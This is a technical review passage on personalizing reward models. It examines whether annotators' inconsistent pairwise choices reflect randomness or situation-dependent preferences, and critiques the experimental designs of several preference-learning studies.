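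Too little data probably explains much of the failure on PRISM. *Drift* (2025), another paper on adapting a language model as it generates text, points out that each PRISM user provides at most 50 examples, too few to build a trustworthy personal reward model. Lack of data is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, where about 135 of the median user's 225 comparisons went into training. By the earlier formula, that is enough to beat the population average on a single trait if the user differs from the average by more than 4.3 points. Learning many traits at once takes more data, but even users with over 250 comparisons showed no sign of a gain.

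The model class could also be the problem. Eldagla and colleagues took their representation from a reward model trained to score each response the same way for every user, which may discard details that matter only to some people. User embeddings did help when Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the network itself on the Reddit summaries. The two studies used different data, so researchers would have to run both kinds of model on the same users to tell whether fine-tuning made the difference. They should also report the loss on held-out comparisons, which can improve even when accuracy doesn't.

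Self-conflict alone is a poor explanation for a gain of zero. With a flip rate of 20%, a real gain of five points would still show up as three, which is much larger than the variation of about 0.2 points between runs in the effect of the personal part in Eldagla and colleagues' experiment. The users can't have been answering at random either, because the common score predicted about 67% of their choices, so their accuracy ceiling must be at least about 67%. Personalization could add only one point if the ceiling were 68%, but there would be 13 points left to gain if it were 80%, though a better common score might account for some of them.

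Self-conflict can still make the other problems worse. With a flip rate of 20%, 135 training comparisons of close pairs carry about as much information as 49 without flips, and a model with too little data misses weak personal tastes first. Preferences that change with the situation would be even harder for this model to detect, because it gives each person a single weight for detail, which averages over situations and may end up close to everyone else's.

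## Whether a person's contradictions disappear once the situation is known

Some of a person's choices may seem contradictory only because the person wants different things in different situations. If so, a model given the situation as input could predict choices that look inconsistent when the only input is who the person is. This is the only way personalization could reduce self-conflict.

### One weight for length, or one for each topic

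Suppose a user compares pairs of short and long answers, with half the pairs about code and half about health. They pick the short answer 90% of the time on code and the long one 90% of the time on health. A simple personal model scores each answer as a weight w times its length, and the long answer in each pair is one unit longer than the short one. The user picks the long answer in half of all comparisons, so the best w is zero. With that weight, the model predicts 50% for every pair, and its mean loss is 0.69. With a separate weight for each topic, the best weights are −2.20 for code and 2.20 for health. Accuracy rises to 90% and the loss falls to 0.33.

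The variance of this user's choices is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the difference between topics and 0.09 from wavering within each topic. Knowing the topic can't remove the 0.09. If the user judges the same two answers about code on Monday and Thursday and reverses their choice, the model makes the same prediction both times because the topic hasn't changed. Something else may have changed, such as a deadline, but a model can use that only if the dataset records it.

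A pooled reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to score short answers about code higher if most users prefer them. Low-rank and embedding methods can also learn a topic-dependent preference that several users share. A preference that only one person has is harder to learn, because the model has only that person's few comparisons on each topic.

The situation can also change how reliably someone judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common model that gives each annotator a number β for how closely their choices follow the scores:

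P(A over B) = σ( β · ( r(A) − r(B) ) ).

According to the review, this β stays the same in every context. Suppose instead that an annotator has a β of 1 on recipes and 0.25 on medicine. With a score gap of 2.20, they pick the better response 90% of the time on recipes and 63% on medicine. Most of their reversals would concern medicine, although their underlying preferences would not change. Giving the model the topic would improve its probabilities without changing which response it predicts.

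### Working out which situation applies

Prompts often leave out the circumstance that matters. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the example of a medical question, where the better answer may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They propose working out the context first and then predicting the preference within it. If c is the true context and ĉ the model's guess, the error in the predicted score gap is at most

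|true gap in c − predicted gap in c| + |predicted gap in c − predicted gap in ĉ|.

A model that often mistakes the context gains little from predicting well within each context. In the length example, suppose the model predicts a gap of 2.00 for health questions, where the true gap is 2.20, and −1.80 for code questions. If it recognizes a health question, the error is 0.20. If it mistakes the question for one about code, the second term adds 3.80.

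Pitis and colleagues assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula once the user's intent is fixed, so any contradictions that remain within a situation must be random. To train and test models, they had GPT-4 Turbo generate over 20,000 examples in which the first response is better in one context and the second is better in another. These examples test whether a model uses context, but they don't show how often a real person's preferences reverse. *MiCRo* (2025) uses the same dataset to test a router, a component that weights several learned preferences according to the context. The router needs only 50 context-labelled examples per attribute.

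Language models in 2025 had difficulty inferring the context from a user's history. In *CUPID* (2025), a benchmark of conversations in which users reveal their preferences gradually, ten models had to infer which preferences applied in a new context. More than half of what each model inferred was wrong or irrelevant (precision below 50%), and each missed over a third of what it should have found. People in *PairPref*'s validation study almost always agreed on whether a preference applied, but they were shown the preference and didn't have to infer it.

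### Retrieving preferences by topic

The method in *EXACT*, published in February 2026, looks up what a user preferred on a similar prompt. It starts from a list of 42 attributes, such as "formal", "concise" and "humor". For each of the user's past comparisons, it looks for a set A of three attributes that, when added to the prompt x, gives a high value of

ln π(chosen | x, A) − ln π(rejected | x, A),

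where π is the probability that a language model gives to a response. There are 11,480 possible sets, so the method adds one attribute at a time, which takes 123 evaluations. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar past prompt and adds that prompt's attributes. A new question about code might retrieve "concise" from an old one.

The researchers also prove a theorem that favours retrieval. It treats each prompt as a point that varies randomly around the centre of its topic, and assumes that the centres are far apart compared with that variation. Pooling averages all the points, whereas retrieval estimates a centre for each topic and assigns a new prompt to the nearest one. If two equally common topics are centred at −1 and 1 on a line, the pooled average approaches 0 as prompts accumulate, which leaves a squared error of 1 for either topic. Retrieval's error keeps shrinking, apart from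 a small term for prompts assigned to the wrong topic.

But the theorem covers only the positions of prompts, not choices or preferences. It would also hold for a user who wants short answers on every topic. To conclude that retrieval predicts preferences better, we also have to assume that preferences differ between topics and are similar within them, which is what is in question.

Dividing a user's data by topic also makes each estimate less reliable, because it rests on fewer comparisons. Fitting a separate model to each person has the same drawback. Suppose a user makes 20 comparisons, five on each of four topics, and picks the longer answer about half the time. An estimate from one topic's five comparisons is then more accurate for that topic than the user's overall average only if the user's true rate on the topic differs from that average by more than about 19 percentage points.

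The most relevant experiment compares retrieval with using one set of attributes for all of a user's prompts. On the Reddit summaries, a prediction counted as correct if the attributes raised the probability of the chosen summary by a larger factor than they raised the probability of the rejected one.

| Language model | One set for every prompt | Retrieved set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 65.1% |
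| Gemma-2-9B | 57.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2% | 60.8% |

These gains, measured on real people's choices, are larger than most of those from knowing only the user, but repeated prompts may explain some of them. The researchers split each user's comparisons at random, so the same post could appear in both training and testing. For one user, ten test comparisons retrieved only two past posts. If those ten were a fifth of the user's data, as the split implies, about 40 training comparisons covered just eight posts. Retrieval could have captured what the user liked in summaries of one particular post, rather than anything about the topic. Keeping all comparisons of a post together, in either training or testing, would rule this out.

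The samples were also small, with ten users and about 40 test comparisons in each run on PRISM. Chance alone should make accuracy vary by about seven points between such samples, but the method's reported standard deviation across three samples was below one point for every language model. The description of the experiment doesn't explain why the results varied so little.

The researchers illustrate a preference that shifts with context using a user who chose the longer summary of one Reddit post and the shorter summary of another. Each preference rests on a single comparison, and both posts are about personal relationships. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would show the same reversal on half of all pairs of posts.

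### Training one model on both sides of a conflict

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, tell the model which preference applies instead of having it find out from a similar prompt. Their method, preference-paired fine-tuning, trains a language model on the same scenario under two opposite preferences. The model might have to choose between a start-up and a secure job, for example, once for someone who likes risk and once for someone who avoids it. The loss is

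λ₊ · L(x, p₊, y₊) + λ₋ · L(x, p₋, y₋),

where x is the scenario, p₊ and p₋ are the two preferences, y₊ and y₋ are the matching answers, and L is the ordinary loss for predicting the text of an answer. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ are usually equal. These labels don't contradict each other, because the preference is part of the input.

GPT-4o, not real people, wrote the scenarios, options and labels in the researchers' Value Conflict Dilemma dataset. Its 4,652 items cover four pairs of values: taking or avoiding risk, competing or collaborating, immediate or delayed gratification, and intuition or analysis. Annotators checked 200 scenarios and agreed with about 98% of the labels. Their agreement shows that the options express the intended values, but not that anyone switches between those values.

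Training on only one side of a conflict led to poor results on the other. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, picked a suitable option 85% of the time for the preference it was trained on and 35% of the time for the opposite one. Paired fine-tuning raised these figures to 88% and 82%, while ordinary fine-tuning on both sides gave 85% and 74%. Across three models, paired fine-tuning's average accuracy on this dataset was 2 to 15 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on both sides.

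The headline accuracy of 96.67% comes from a second dataset, about behaviours such as flattery and inventing facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on both sides of a conflict reached the same accuracy. With equal weights, the two methods minimize the same total loss and differ mainly in whether both sides enter the same training update.

Wang and colleagues also use three of a user's past choices to infer which preference applies, and they report a 44.76% improvement for individual users. But the same number appears in their results as the small model's accuracy on a task where it had to select every suitable option. The main experiments therefore show that a model can follow either of two opposite preferences when told which, but they don't test whether it can predict when a real person will switch.

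### Enough situations can explain any contradiction

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) studied the limits of such explanations. They asked how many rankings it takes to explain a person's choice of one option from each of many menus, if a different ranking can apply to each menu. With N options, N rankings always suffice, because each can put a different option first, so that whatever the person chose is at the top of some ranking. They prove that N − 1 rankings are also always enough, and that nearly all patterns of choice need that many when N is large. They argue that an explanation becomes less meaningful as the number of rankings it needs increases.

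Two rankings are enough to explain any set of pairwise choices, because each choice agrees with either a given ranking or its exact reverse. For example, the ranking A, B, C explains "A over B" and "B over C", and its reverse explains "C over A". The two rankings can even explain opposite answers to the same pair, if we're free to say that the situation changed.

The rule for when each ranking applies therefore matters more than the number of rankings. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a diner who chooses chicken over steak, but steak over chicken when the menu also includes frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The rule is plausible because frog's legs on the menu may be a sign of the quality of the other dishes. "Short for code, long for health" is a similarly simple rule. Pitis and colleagues describe the opposite extreme,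 in which the context includes the preferred response itself. Prediction is then perfect, but working out the context is as hard as writing the right response.

A model can fit a lot of noise with even a few context variables. Suppose a dataset records five yes-or-no facts about each comparison, such as whether it took place on a weekend, giving 32 possible situations. If a user decides 20 comparisons by coin toss, and these are spread at random over the situations, a model that memorizes the usual choice in each situation will fit about 89% of the choices but predict only 50% of new ones. *EXACT* carries a similar risk because it can choose among 11,480 attribute sets to explain a single choice. Finding different sets for different prompts is therefore weak evidence that the user's preferences differ between those prompts.

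A model that uses the situation must be tested on new comparisons, and it should predict them better than a model given the user but not the situation. Researchers can also shuffle the situation labels among a user's training comparisons and retrain the model. If it predicts new choices just as well after shuffling, its accuracy didn't come from the situation.

### Repeating the same pairs within and across situations

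To separate the effect of the situation from randomness, researchers need the same person to judge the same pairs several times, both within one situation and across different ones. Suppose three people compare a short answer with a long one, sometimes in a hurry and sometimes with time to read. Each picks the long answer half the time overall, so a single weight on length would be zero for all three.

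| | Picks long in a hurry | Picks long with time | Changes answer within a situation | Changes answer between situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 90% | 18% | 82% |
| Second person | 30% | 70% | 42% | 58% |
| Third person | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of picking the long answer in the two situations, then

(rate of change between situations) − (average rate of change within them) = (p₁ − p₂)².

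The difference is 0.64 for the first person, 0.16 for the second and zero for the third. A difference above zero doesn't always mean that the preference reverses. Someone who picks the long answer 90% of the time when unhurried and 63% of the time when hurried may just be judging less carefully in a hurry, so researchers should also check whether the answer the person picks more often changes with the situation.

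Strong effects would be easy to find. For the second person, though, researchers would need about 76 repeats of each kind for the difference to reach twice its sampling error, so they would probably have to combine results from many people. They should also assign the situation themselves, for example by setting a time limit, because people may ask different questions when they are in a hurry.

Testing the effect of topic requires a slightly different design, because changing the topic changes the prompt and therefore the pair of responses. Researchers could prepare several pairs on each topic, with similar differences in length, and show each pair to the same person more than once. Reversals on the same pair would measure randomness, and differences in the person's choices across pairs on one topic would show how far a preference extends beyond a single prompt. Differences between topics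 would count as an effect of topic only if they exceeded both of these.

None of the retests described earlier deliberately varied the situation, so their repeat rates may reflect both situational changes and randomness. This matters if developers use such rates to weight annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining a person's consistency across time, wording and order into one reliability score, then multiplying the loss on that person's labels by it. Someone who wants short answers when in a hurry and long ones otherwise would get a low score if the repeats took place in different situations. Training would then give that person's labels less weight, even though their choices are predictable once the situation is known.
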